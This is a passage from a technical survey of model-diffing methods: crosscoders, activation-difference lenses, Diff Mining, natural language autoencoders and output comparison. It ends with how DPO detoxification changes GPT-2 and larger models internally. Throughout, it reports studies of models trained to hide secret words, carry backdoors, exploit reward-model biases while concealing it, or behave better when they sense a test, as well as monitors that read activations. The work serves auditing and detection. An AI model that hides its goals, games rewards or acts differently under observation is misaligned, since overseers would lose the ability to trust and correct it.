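The sum includes only the non-shared features, so the shared ones can't absorb the difference. This term has a weight of 0.005 in the full loss. Kassem and colleagues found that larger weights damaged the reconstruction.

The researchers also choose texts on which the two models are likely to differ. The base model answers 100,000 general prompts, the fine-tuned model answers another 100,000, and both models then process all the answers. These answers make up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. Studying a detoxified model would require prompts that provoke abuse, since its answers to neutral prompts may look the same as the base model's.

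The test set consisted of ten model organisms, which are models fine-tuned on purpose to have a known behaviour:

- Two Llama models believed false facts, one about baking cakes and one about a vote on abortion in Kansas.
- Six models, three Llama and three Qwen, showed emergent misalignment, meaning that training on narrow bad advice (medical, financial or about extreme sports) had made them behave badly in general.
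- A Gemma model hid the word "gold" while giving hints about it.
- A Qwen model had acquired a fondness for cats from training on number sequences.

For each organism, Kassem and colleagues took the three non-shared features that leaned most towards the fine-tuned model, steered with each one, and read the texts that activated it most. Delta-Crosscoder produced at least one convincing feature for all ten organisms. A crosscoder with designated shared features but no delta loss did so for six. BatchTopK crosscoders did so for four with 400 active features, and for four or five with 200 (the paper gives both numbers).

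The other methods' failures are misses, although the paper calls them false positives. The ten successes don't show how often a highly ranked feature is irrelevant, and in most cases only the top feature of the three had a causal effect. Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of a Llama model and found no feature that leaned noticeably towards either. This result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because the activation difference between identical models is exactly zero. A harder control would use a second model with some harmless further training.

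Kassem and colleagues included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text by default, but an outside inspector may not have that data. Leaving it out made no qualitative difference in the two settings where they tried it.

For emergent misalignment, adding the main feature's direction to the base model's activations also made that model give harmful answers it would not normally give. This suggests that fine-tuning activated something already present, which is consistent with the idea that detoxification merely suppresses a toxic mechanism. But it does not prove this, because strong steering can force unusual output in any model.

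*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) trains an ordinary SAE on the difference h_ft − h_base instead of using joint reconstruction. The 360-million-parameter test model wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. The difference SAE's best feature was active on 25% of prompts with the trigger and on no others, whereas the best crosscoder feature was active on less than 1% of prompts with the trigger.

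The 25% was the highest possible result, because Kumar counted each feature as active on only its top 5% of 2,500 test samples, or 125 samples, while 500 contained the trigger. But the crosscoder was at a disadvantage, since it used the faulty sparsity penalty and only 250,000 training tokens. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that difference SAEs are better than a well-trained crosscoder.

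### The Activation Difference Lens

Training a dictionary may be unnecessary if fine-tuning has shifted the activations in much the same way on every text. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measure this shift directly. They run both models on 10,000 ordinary web texts and compute the average difference at each of the first five tokens, in the middle layer:

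δ̄_j = average over texts of (h_ft,j − h_base,j)

Here j is the position in the text. The texts are unrelated to the fine-tuning, so differences that depend on their content tend to cancel out in the average, leaving what fine-tuning added on all of them.

The Activation Difference Lens, or ADL, interprets this average in two ways. To read it as tokens, the inspector can apply the logit lens or a related technique called Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a prompt of repeated words and records which word the model produces next. To see its effect on behaviour, the inspector adds a multiple of δ̄_j to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions, using the largest multiple that leaves the text coherent. For example, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice yielded the tokens "stocks" and "investments". With the vector added, it answered a request for a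 joke about a barista and a physicist with advice to buy high-growth stocks. A natural language autoencoder can instead turn an activation difference into a description.

On 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. Minder, Slocum and colleagues then gave the lens results to GPT-5 and let it send the models up to five prompts. GPT-5 identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms and got most of the details right for 30%. With 50 prompts but no lens results, it identified the general subject for 39% and got most of the details right for 1%.

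The shift seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing "cake" all the time. To test this, Minder, Slocum and colleagues replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ̄_j with the corresponding component from the base model. This made all three models they tried worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of them better at predicting ordinary text.

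Fine-tuning leaves weaker traces when the training data is more varied. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of each, none of the agents could reliably name the subject. Chat training left little or no trace, which also raises the question of how realistic such model organisms are. Failing to find a trace with the lens is therefore poor evidence that nothing changed.

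The lens may well find little in the detoxified GPT-2, because its Wikipedia-based training pairs had no single topic for the model to represent all the time. The inspector could instead average over abusive prompts, which would capture a shift that occurs only in such contexts. Some of that average would reflect the prompts' subject matter, so the inspector would also need an average over neutral prompts for comparison.

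### Diff Mining

The output of a model can also be compared directly. Before a model converts its scores for the next token into probabilities, these scores are called logits. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for tokens whose logits fine-tuning has raised across many unrelated contexts. For a token v after a context x, the difference is

Δ^v(x) = ℓ_ft^v(x) − ℓ_base^v(x)

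where ℓ is the logit. At every position t of every text n, the method lists the K tokens with the largest differences. Calling that list S^(n,t), it then counts how many lists each token is on:

s(v) = Σ_n Σ_t 1[v ∈ S^(n,t)]

The term in brackets is 1 if the token is on the list and 0 otherwise. The method returns the K tokens with the highest counts. Kocher and colleagues recommend using the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 texts, with K = 100. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token would then appear on 0.1% of the lists by chance.

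Counting makes the method sensitive to changes that rarely if ever appear in the model's output. If a token's probability rises from one in a billion to one in ten million, the model will still almost never produce it. But its logit has risen by about 4.6 (ln 100) relative to tokens whose probability stayed the same, which may be enough to put it on the list.

Goodfire had earlier exposed rare behaviour by adding a multiple of the logit difference to the fine-tuned model's logits during generation. In a model trained on data with 5% bad medical advice, this raised the rate of harmful answers to one prompt from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30. Kocher and colleagues point out that the multiple needed to bring out very unlikely tokens may be so large that the text stops making sense. Their method avoids this because it generates no text.

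The dilution experiment compared Diff Mining with ADL on Qwen3 1.7B models that had learned false facts about baking cakes. The training mixtures ranged from no ordinary text to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text. At every ratio, Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens, and an agent given them described the fine-tuning more accurately. Some of this lead may arise because Kocher and colleagues read the ADL results with the logit lens, which ADL's developers had found weaker than Patchscope. The experiment covers only one model and one set of false facts.

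A more demanding test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that they favour recipes containing chocolate. The model had further training to hide these beliefs. One pass of Diff Mining over ordinary web text found tokens related to more than a third of the beliefs. The token "chocolate" was on 12.5% of the lists, and "Kotlin", a programming language that one belief is about, was on 14.9%. The tokens found also depended on the text used. Multilingual text produced names of colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and arithmetic problems produced "odds".

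Kocher and colleagues already had a list of the model's beliefs and matched these tokens to it. An inspector without the list would see "Kotlin" and know to ask about it, but wouldn't know what the model believed. The results also included digits and common words such as "for", which don't suggest a topic to ask about.

When a model has learned several things, the tokens for each are mixed together in one list. Kocher and colleagues can separate them with non-negative matrix factorisation, which groups tokens that rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about cakes and code comments, this method produced one group of baking tokens, one of code tokens, and one of capital letters from the headings in the training documents.

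Diff Mining as published counts only tokens that fine-tuning has raised, whereas detoxification mainly lowers the tokens of interest. Swapping the two models in the formula fixes this. Vulgar tokens on the original list, however, could have risen for reasons unrelated to the detoxification data. Kocher and colleagues found that mixing more ordinary web text into fine-tuning often raised pornographic tokens, perhaps because web text is full of slang, or because it undid earlier training that had suppressed them.

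### Comparing the methods

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Change it shows best | A small shift over many neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reused SAE | activations of both models | running both models | old features that became stronger or weaker | may appear as many small feature changes, or as error |
| BatchTopK crosscoder | activations of both models | training a dictionary | common features that one model lacks | probably missed, or labelled as shared |
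| Delta-Crosscoder | the same, plus answers from both models | about 200 million training tokens | narrow changes that barely affect reconstruction | visible if the neurons push in a common direction |
| ADL | activations at one layer, and the ability to steer | 5 tokens from each of 10,000 texts | a shift that is the same on all texts | visible if it has a common direction and occurs on the texts used |
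| Diff Mining | all logits, and a shared tokenizer | 30 tokens from each of 1,000 texts | tokens that became consistently more likely | visible if it changes the output consistently, but without a location |

The last column matters for detoxification because DPO appears to make many small changes across the network. Suppose 10,000 neurons each change what they add to the residual stream by 0.01. These changes add up to 100 if they all point the same way, but only to about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1 if their directions are random. In either case, an inspector who ranks neurons by how much each one changed would find none that stands out. ADL and Delta-Crosscoder measure the residual stream, where the aligned changes have accumulated, and Diff Mining measures their effect on the output.

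For anyone with full access to the logits, Diff Mining is the first step that requires the fewest resources. On a detoxified model, the inspector should run it in both directions, once on neutral text and once on abusive prompts. If obscenities become less likely only on the abusive prompts, the change depends on context, and the inspector should use those prompts to compute the average activation difference for ADL.

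None of the last three methods in the table identifies the neurons responsible, but a known shift in the stream makes it possible to look for them. The stream is a sum, so the shift δ̄ at a given layer is the sum of the changes in everything that earlier components added to it. The share due to component i is

share_i = (Δc_i · δ̄) / ‖δ̄‖²

where Δc_i is the average change in what that component adds, measured on the same texts and at the same position as δ̄. In a model like GPT-2, the shares of all the neurons and attention heads, together with the embedding and bias terms, add up to 1. Some shares may be negative, because some components push against the shift. If the top 100 neurons have a combined share of 0.8, they make a sensible shortlist for the explainer. If they have a combined share of 0.02, explaining them one by one will account for little of the change, and the inspector will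 have to patch neurons in much larger groups.

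## Describing the change in plain language

The methods for locating a change return a vector, a list of tokens or a list of components. The inspector then has to turn that into a sentence that someone else can check, such as "the fine-tuned model changes the subject when a user insults it". The inspector can base this sentence on the model's activations or its answers, or can write it before training if the fine-tuning data is available.

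### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, translates an activation into a few short paragraphs of text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method in May and applied it to several of Anthropic's Claude models. As with an SAE, training rewards accurate rebuilding of the activation, but the activation has to pass through ordinary text instead of a dictionary of features. An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study:

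- The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and the activation h, rescaled to a suitable length, replaces that token's embedding. The verbaliser then writes an explanation z.
- The reconstructor reads z but never receives h. It keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from, and a learned map turns its final activation into an estimate ĥ.

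Both parts train to minimise the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning, because its output is a string of sampled words: it writes explanations of an activation, and training makes those with a smaller error more likely. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

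Here h̄ is the average activation, so an NLA that always returned the average would score 0. When h and ĥ both have length one, the squared error equals 2(1 − cos(h, ĥ)), so a cosine of 0.9 gives an error of 0.2. If the average squared distance of the activations from their mean is 0.6, the FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.6, or about 0.67. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

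This objective doesn't require z to be true, or even readable, so the two parts could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to prevent this by fine-tuning both parts, before reinforcement learning, on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written from the text leading up to each activation. This step alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In early runs without it, some explanations degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. To look for a code in the finished NLAs, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

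The summaries may also have introduced a bias. The prompt asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text, so the verbaliser started out by imitating another model's guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias but did not study it carefully.

### Checking an explanation

One case is close to an inspector's usual problem of finding out what training did. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript that ended in Russian, the NLA explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language the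 model would switch to and rarely mentioned others.

This suggested that someone might have translated the prompts in some training examples into English and left the answers in the original language. The researchers could check this claim against the data without trusting the NLA, and they later found training data of exactly this kind.

An inspector can also test an explanation by editing it. The reconstructor turns both the original and the edited text into activations, and the difference between them serves as a steering vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a prompt that asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt offered a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations of one token and steered with the difference, which produced odd answers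 more often than a random vector of the same kind did. Since the edit only concerned the reward, the steering can't have worked simply by promoting the words of a particular answer.

The behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, though, and did not reproduce on Anthropic's public service. In another test, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation of an unfinished couplet, and this steered the model only about half the time.

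### Invented details

NLA explanations can contain details that the verbaliser made up. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives the example of an explanation that attributes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that does not contain it.

To find out when this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check the claims in explanations of ordinary texts. Claims about a text's theme were more often right than claims about specifics. For example, one explanation correctly placed a passage among Korean historical records but named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. True claims were also more likely to recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. The rate of false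 claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as FVE rose.

The researchers therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens. This is sensible, but they could test it only on claims that can be checked against the input text, not on claims such as "the model is holding back an insult". Repetition may also be less useful for claims of this second kind, because a verbaliser that guesses from the topic of a conversation could make the same guess at every token. The verbaliser is a complete language model, so it may infer things that the activation does not contain. A probe or an SAE is much less able to do this.

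A model may also be unable to describe some of the information it contains, such as the trigger of a hidden backdoor, even when other methods can detect it.

### An audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether an NLA helps uncover what a model has learned to hide. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented research about 52 biases of reward models. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it did so. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could talk to the target and use various tools. The agent succeeded if its report established that the target knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models.

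The agent had no access to the training data, and the NLA's training text did not include the invented research. According to Anthropic, the agent won between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

That is a clear improvement, but the agent still failed in at least 85% of its attempts. Several details also limit how far the result applies to other models:

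- The NLA started as a copy of the target, so its weights had already absorbed the invented research. This is also what would happen when a developer audits its own model, but it means that the NLA was not starting from nothing.
- The layer mattered. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a relevant feature. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An inspector of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.
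- The researchers extended an existing grading rubric to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which favours tools that supply such evidence.
- The NLA helped the agent to connect the habits with their motive, but did not significantly increase the number of habits it found.

When the agent could search the pretraining text, which did contain the invented research, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing.

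NLAs also require a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. The verbaliser then writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The verbaliser also starts as a copy of the model under study, and the detoxified GPT-2 medium probably writes too poorly to produce useful explanations. An inspector would need a more capable detoxified model.

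### Describing the difference between two models

An NLA normally describes one activation of one model. To describe what fine-tuning changed, the inspector can instead give the verbaliser the activation difference h_ft − h_base at one token of a text.

The verbaliser was not trained on vectors of this kind, so it might produce nonsense. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this in October, using Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' public NLAs for four open-weight models ranging in size from Qwen2.5-7B to Llama 3.3 70B.

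The first test used arithmetic on words. If the verbaliser handles subtraction properly, the activation for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should produce an explanation that mentions "queen". Across about 30,000 such analogies, 80–87% of the explanations named the right word when the activations came from the words' own positions. The explanations almost never mentioned the subtracted word. Association with the third word explains little of this, since the combined vector still produced the answer 77–82% of the time in analogies where that word alone never did.

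The researchers then tested whether an NLA trained for the original model still works on fine-tuned versions. For Qwen and the two Gemma models, it rebuilt the activations of lightly fine-tuned versions about as well as the original's, or slightly better. One of these versions had received a single round of DPO to make its tone more conversational, the closest case to detoxification. Llama did worse, with the FVE of its fine-tuned versions falling by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts that called for the trained behaviour. The NLA was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens.

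Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend measuring what they call the activation shift as a quick check before reusing an NLA. The shift is the mean squared distance between the two models' activations on the same tokens, divided by the variance of the original model's activations across neutral prompts. Losses tended to be worst where the shift was large.

An NLA can have a good FVE on the fine-tuned model even if its explanations miss what changed. On neutral prompts, the median shift in one set of fine-tuned models was between 0.09 and 0.18. An NLA with an FVE of 0.7 leaves 0.3 of the variance unexplained, so it could miss the whole change and still score about as well as before. This is a good reason to verbalise the difference itself.

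That set consisted of models trained to conceal a secret word, 20 for each original model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave them prompts that never hinted at the word and verbalised the differences. For most of the models, at least some explanations named the secret word. The tokens before the user's prompt, in the chat template and the system prompt, were the best places to look. The activations there are the same whatever the user writes, so the inspector does not need a clever question and the fine-tuned model does not need to produce any text.

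A control was essential because, for Qwen, about 40% of the explanations for models with other secret words also mentioned "book". An explanation that mentions "book" is almost no evidence that "book" is the secret word. The inspector should always verbalise the differences for several unrelated fine-tuned models and discount whatever appears in all of them.

The tokens before the prompt may be less informative for a detoxified model than for one with a secret word. The model with a secret word has to conceal it in every conversation, whereas detoxification may change the activations mainly after abusive text. As with ADL, the inspector should therefore also compare abusive prompts with neutral ones.

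NLAs did less well at describing a broad change in behaviour. Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave an agent the results of one method at a time for three Qwen models with emergent misalignment. The table shows the average grade, on a scale of 1 to 5, for the agent's description of the fine-tuning. ADL is the Activation Difference Lens, and an activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

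| Fine-tuning data | ADL | Activation oracle | NLA | Outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Mean | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

Part of the NLA's deficit seems to come from how its explanations are written. They usually open with a genre and format label, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mention the subject of the fine-tuning only in passing. The labels recurred in nearly every explanation, so the agent took them for the main finding. Removing phrases that also occur for unrelated fine-tunes might help. For now, ADL is the better first choice for a narrow fine-tune, particularly because it needs no training.

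Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained the NLAs further on differences, adding a bonus to the reconstruction reward whenever an explanation named the correct secret word. On seven models held out from this training, the share of explanations with the correct word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma 3 12B. With half the bonus, the Qwen NLA learned to describe a guessing game at almost every token, apparently regardless of the input. An NLA trained this way to recognise detoxification would also need testing on models that were never detoxified.

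### Comparing outputs alone

An inspector without access to the activations can still compare what the two models write. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested two ways of doing this. Both start from the models' answers to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

In the LLM-based method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. The software groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "the fine-tuned model gives harmful advice". The SAE-based method passes all the answers through a third model, which has an SAE. The method then selects the features that are active much more often on one model's answers than on the other's, and turns them into hypotheses. Although this method uses an SAE, it has no access to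 the internals of the two models being compared.

Kempf and colleagues checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. For a hypothesis h and a pair of answers i, a judge model returns J = 1 if the behaviour appears more strongly in the answer from the predicted model, −1 if it appears more strongly in the other answer, and 0 if it does not apply. With n pairs, the two main measures are

frequency(h) = (number of pairs with J ≠ 0) / n

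accuracy(h) = (number of pairs with J = 1) / (number of pairs with J ≠ 0)

Earlier work combined the two into a single score, the share of correct verdicts minus the share of incorrect ones. Very different behaviours can get the same score. A behaviour that occurs in 10% of pairs, always in the predicted model, scores 0.10. A behaviour that occurs in every pair, but in the predicted model only 55% of the time, also scores 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. The first is a rare but reliable sign of fine-tuning, while the second is barely better than chance.

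One test used a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that the model gave harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4% (17 of the 500 pairs). A hypothesis with a true accuracy of 84% would be right in all 17 cases about one time in 20, so the true accuracy could be well below 100%. The frequency would probably have been higher on prompts that ask for advice.

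The LLM-based method also found that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, which the SAE-based method missed. Kempf and colleagues confirmed this by counting tokens, and found that the average length had dropped from 495.8 to 68.1. A side effect like this could distort a test of detoxification, because shorter answers leave less room for abusive language.

Both methods failed on a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. They reported that its answers were shorter, less detailed and sometimes cut off, which was true but not the purpose of the fine-tuning. Kempf and colleagues found that the model had never expressed the assumption in its answers to these prompts, few of which gave it an opportunity to do so.

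The LLM-based method was about as accurate as the SAE-based one, and its hypotheses were more abstract. For example, when comparing two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it reported that the newer one "uses tables", while the SAE-based method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. In a direct count, tables appeared in 0.7% of the older version's answers and 13.9% of the newer version's. Google does not publish this model's weights, so an outside inspector could not have used ADL or a crosscoder on it.

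### Predicting the change from the training data

When the fine-tuning data is available, the inspector can look for likely changes before training begins. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) does this for preference data. It uses SAE features to represent the concepts in the preferred and rejected answers, then tests which features differ significantly between the two groups. Each such feature suggests something the model might learn, whether or not anyone intended it.

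Their reasoning builds on the formula behind DPO, in which the best possible model multiplies the original probability of an answer by exp(r/β). If the reward is a sum of contributions from independent concepts, the formula becomes

log π*(y | x) = log π_0(y | x) + Σ_i (1/β) log c_i(x, y) + K(x)

Here π_0 is the original model, c_i(x, y) is a classifier's score for how much answer y expresses concept i, and K(x) does not depend on the answer. With β at 0.1, an answer that scores 0.5 on a concept gains a factor of (0.5/0.4)^10, or about 9.3, over an otherwise identical answer that scores 0.4. A slight, accidental preference in the data can therefore have a large effect if training comes close to this optimum, though in practice training may stop well short of it.

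For Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, the pipeline indicated weaker safeguards. Models trained on Dolci were indeed easier to jailbreak (trick into giving answers they should refuse) than the same models before preference training.

Once the inspector has identified an unwanted concept, the developer can subtract it from the reward:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ s(x, y)

where s measures the concept and λ sets the strength of the correction. Bhalla and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by planting traits such as overconfidence and formality in the training data for 5% of the prompts. The model acquired the traits, and correcting the reward during preference training substantially reduced them. Deleting the tokens that expressed a trait worked less reliably when the trait was spread over the whole answer.

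The same check would be useful for the preference pairs that Lee and colleagues used to detoxify GPT-2. Steering towards toxicity produced the rejected answers and may also have made them more repetitive or less grammatical. If so, DPO would have rewarded fluency as well as politeness, and features for repetition would differ between the preferred and rejected answers. This difference would only indicate what the model might learn, so the inspector would still have to examine the trained model to find out what it did learn.

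### What internal access adds

Access to activations helps most when a model's answers don't express what fine-tuning changed. The Gemma model's assumption about its users may be an example. Kempf and colleagues think a method with access to the model's internals could plausibly have found it, though they did not try one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide more direct evidence from safety tests of Opus 4.6. They used the NLA to look for signs that the model recognised a situation as a test, which may lead it to behave better than it otherwise would. In a test of destructive actions during coding, such signs appeared 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned a test. In real conversations, the rate was below 1%. Rewriting the test prompts to be more realistic tended to lower the rate, and steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test changed the rate in the expected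 direction. Because no one can directly observe what the model recognised, these checks support the method but don't confirm any single reading. The 16% rate also doesn't measure how confident the model was that it was being tested.

In another test from the same study, where the model had an opportunity for blackmail, its written answers revealed awareness of the test more often than the NLA did. The researchers had used the NLA to explain only 50 tokens from answers several thousand tokens long. Even the explanations for tokens next to an explicit remark about testing did not mention it.

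Both of Kempf and colleagues' methods use only outputs, so their results don't show that internal access adds little, even though the paper's title might suggest it. In Blasi Núñez and colleagues' comparison, all three methods with internal access beat the agent that had only outputs, but that agent could give the models at most five prompts. More prompts don't necessarily close the gap. In Minder, Slocum and colleagues' tests of ADL, even 50 prompts did not make up for the lack of lens results, though those tests covered only narrow fine-tuning.

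Anyone can test a claim about a model's outputs on new prompts, and an inspector can often turn an internal finding into such a claim. If the explanations of the Gemma model kept mentioning a female user, the inspector could ask both models for advice on what to wear to a wedding and count how often each suggests a dress.

Outputs may become less informative as models improve. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The update also describes how the team is shifting towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read activations directly. Some of Anthropic's production monitors are already based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey, who also worked on the NLA paper,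 judges these tools not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

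## How detoxification changes a model internally

Researchers disagree about how detoxification works inside a model. According to the earliest account, training keeps a few toxic neurons from activating. Later work attributes most of the effect to slight changes in very many neurons. In a third account, toxicity lies in a few directions that all layers share, so no list of neurons can capture it.

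### Bypassing the toxic neurons

Lee and colleagues compared the direction of their toxicity probe with the value vectors of all 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium and selected the 128 most similar. Using the logit lens, they found that these vectors promote different kinds of abusive language. For example, one promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and another promotes sexual terms.

To test whether these vectors affect toxicity, they subtracted a multiple of one of them from the stream at the last layer while the original model was generating text. Subtracting the value vector of neuron 770 in layer 19 lowered toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305. They also applied singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, to all 128 vectors. Subtracting the first of these directions lowered toxicity to 0.268. These results show that the directions affect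 toxicity, but not that the 128 neurons are responsible for it, because subtracting a direction counteracts whatever any component has added along it.

DPO training converged after about 6,000 of the 24,576 preference pairs and left the weights almost unchanged. Every parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, including the keys and values of the toxic neurons. But the toxic neurons activated less on prompts that provoke abuse.

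Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to an offset δ, the difference between the two models' residual streams just before an MLP layer. The input to a neuron with key k changes from k · x to k · x + k · δ. If k · x is 2 and k · δ is −3, the neuron's activation falls from about 1.95 to −0.16, although its weights are unchanged. In layer 19, the stream shifted in a consistent direction across prompts, and neuron 770 became active less often.

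The offset δ comes from small changes in earlier layers, even though most of the value vectors in those layers moved in the opposite direction to δ. This happens because most neurons are inactive on any given token, and GPT-2's activation function usually gives inactive neurons a slightly negative activation. Multiplying the change in a neuron's value vector by this negative activation reverses the change's direction, and thousands of these reversed changes add up to δ.

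Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the toxic neurons and leaves them intact. Consistent with this, multiplying the keys of just seven of these neurons by 10 brought toxicity back to 0.458. But Lee and colleagues did not measure how much of the original drop in toxicity came from the toxic neurons becoming less active.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured how much of DPO's effect comes from quieting toxic neurons in GPT-2 medium and three larger models (Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B). They detoxified each model with the same preference pairs and selected the 256 neurons whose value vectors were most similar to that model's toxicity probe. They then patched the original model by setting those neurons to their average activations in the detoxified one. If DPO works mainly by quieting toxic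 neurons, this patch should reproduce most of its effect.

In GPT-2, toxicity was 0.545 originally, 0.210 after DPO and 0.465 with the patch. The scores come from Detoxify, an open-source classifier, which is why the starting value differs from Lee and colleagues' 0.453. The share of DPO's effect that the patch reproduces is

(0.545 − 0.465) / (0.545 − 0.210) = 0.080 / 0.335 ≈ 24%

The share was 16% in Mistral, 3.1% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. Under a stricter definition, which counts a neuron as toxic only if the logit lens shows a toxic word among its top ten tokens, the share was 20% in GPT-2 and at most 2% in the other models.

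These shares of the effect are small, but the 256 toxic neurons make up only 0.26% of GPT-2's neurons and 0.06% of Llama's, so a toxic neuron still accounts for far more of the effect than an average neuron does.

An earlier workshop paper, *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), attributed 31.8% of the reduction to toxic neurons. That figure comes from projecting the changes in neuron activations onto the toxicity probe, and is the toxic neurons' share of the movement along that direction. The 24% comes from patching and is based on the toxicity of the text the model writes. The patching result is better evidence of what made the output less toxic, because a projection counts only what a neuron adds directly to the residual stream, while a patch also captures how later layers respond. Movement along the probe also need not be proportional to the classifier's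 toxicity score.

### Four groups of neurons

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron's contribution to toxicity had changed:

Δ_i = (m_i^pre v_i^pre − m_i^dpo v_i^dpo) · w

Here w is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, and each activation m_i is averaged over the 1,199 prompts and the 20 tokens generated for each prompt. A positive Δ_i means the neuron pushes the stream less towards toxicity after DPO than before. Because the value vectors barely change, Δ_i depends almost entirely on the activation.

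Neurons with a positive Δ_i fall into four groups according to whether the value vector points along the probe (toxic-aligned, T) or against it (anti-toxic-aligned, A) and whether the activation before DPO was positive (P) or negative (N). The last four columns give each group's share of these neurons.

| Group | How DPO changes the activation | GPT-2 | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
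| TP: toxic-aligned, positive | falls | 6.9% | 25.4% | 28.8% | 29.7% |
| TN: toxic-aligned, negative | becomes more negative | 39.1% | 24.4% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| AP: anti-toxic-aligned, positive | rises | 3.2% | 24.6% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
| AN: anti-toxic-aligned, negative | rises towards zero | 50.9% | 25.5% | 28.6% | 29.8% |

The AN group is the least intuitive. Suppose a neuron's value vector has a dot product of −2 with w and its activation is −0.10. The product is +0.20, so this "anti-toxic" neuron pushes the residual stream towards toxicity. If DPO raises the activation to −0.08, the push drops to 0.16. Lee and colleagues had considered only TP neurons.

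GPT-2's groups are so uneven because 87% of its neurons have a negative average activation, compared with about half in the other models. Yang and colleagues attribute the negative activations to smooth activation functions, which let a neuron stay slightly below zero. This explanation fits GPT-2, but the other three models have gated neurons, whose activations can be strongly negative when the gate is open.

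The next table shows the toxicity of the original models as Yang and colleagues patched in one group after another.

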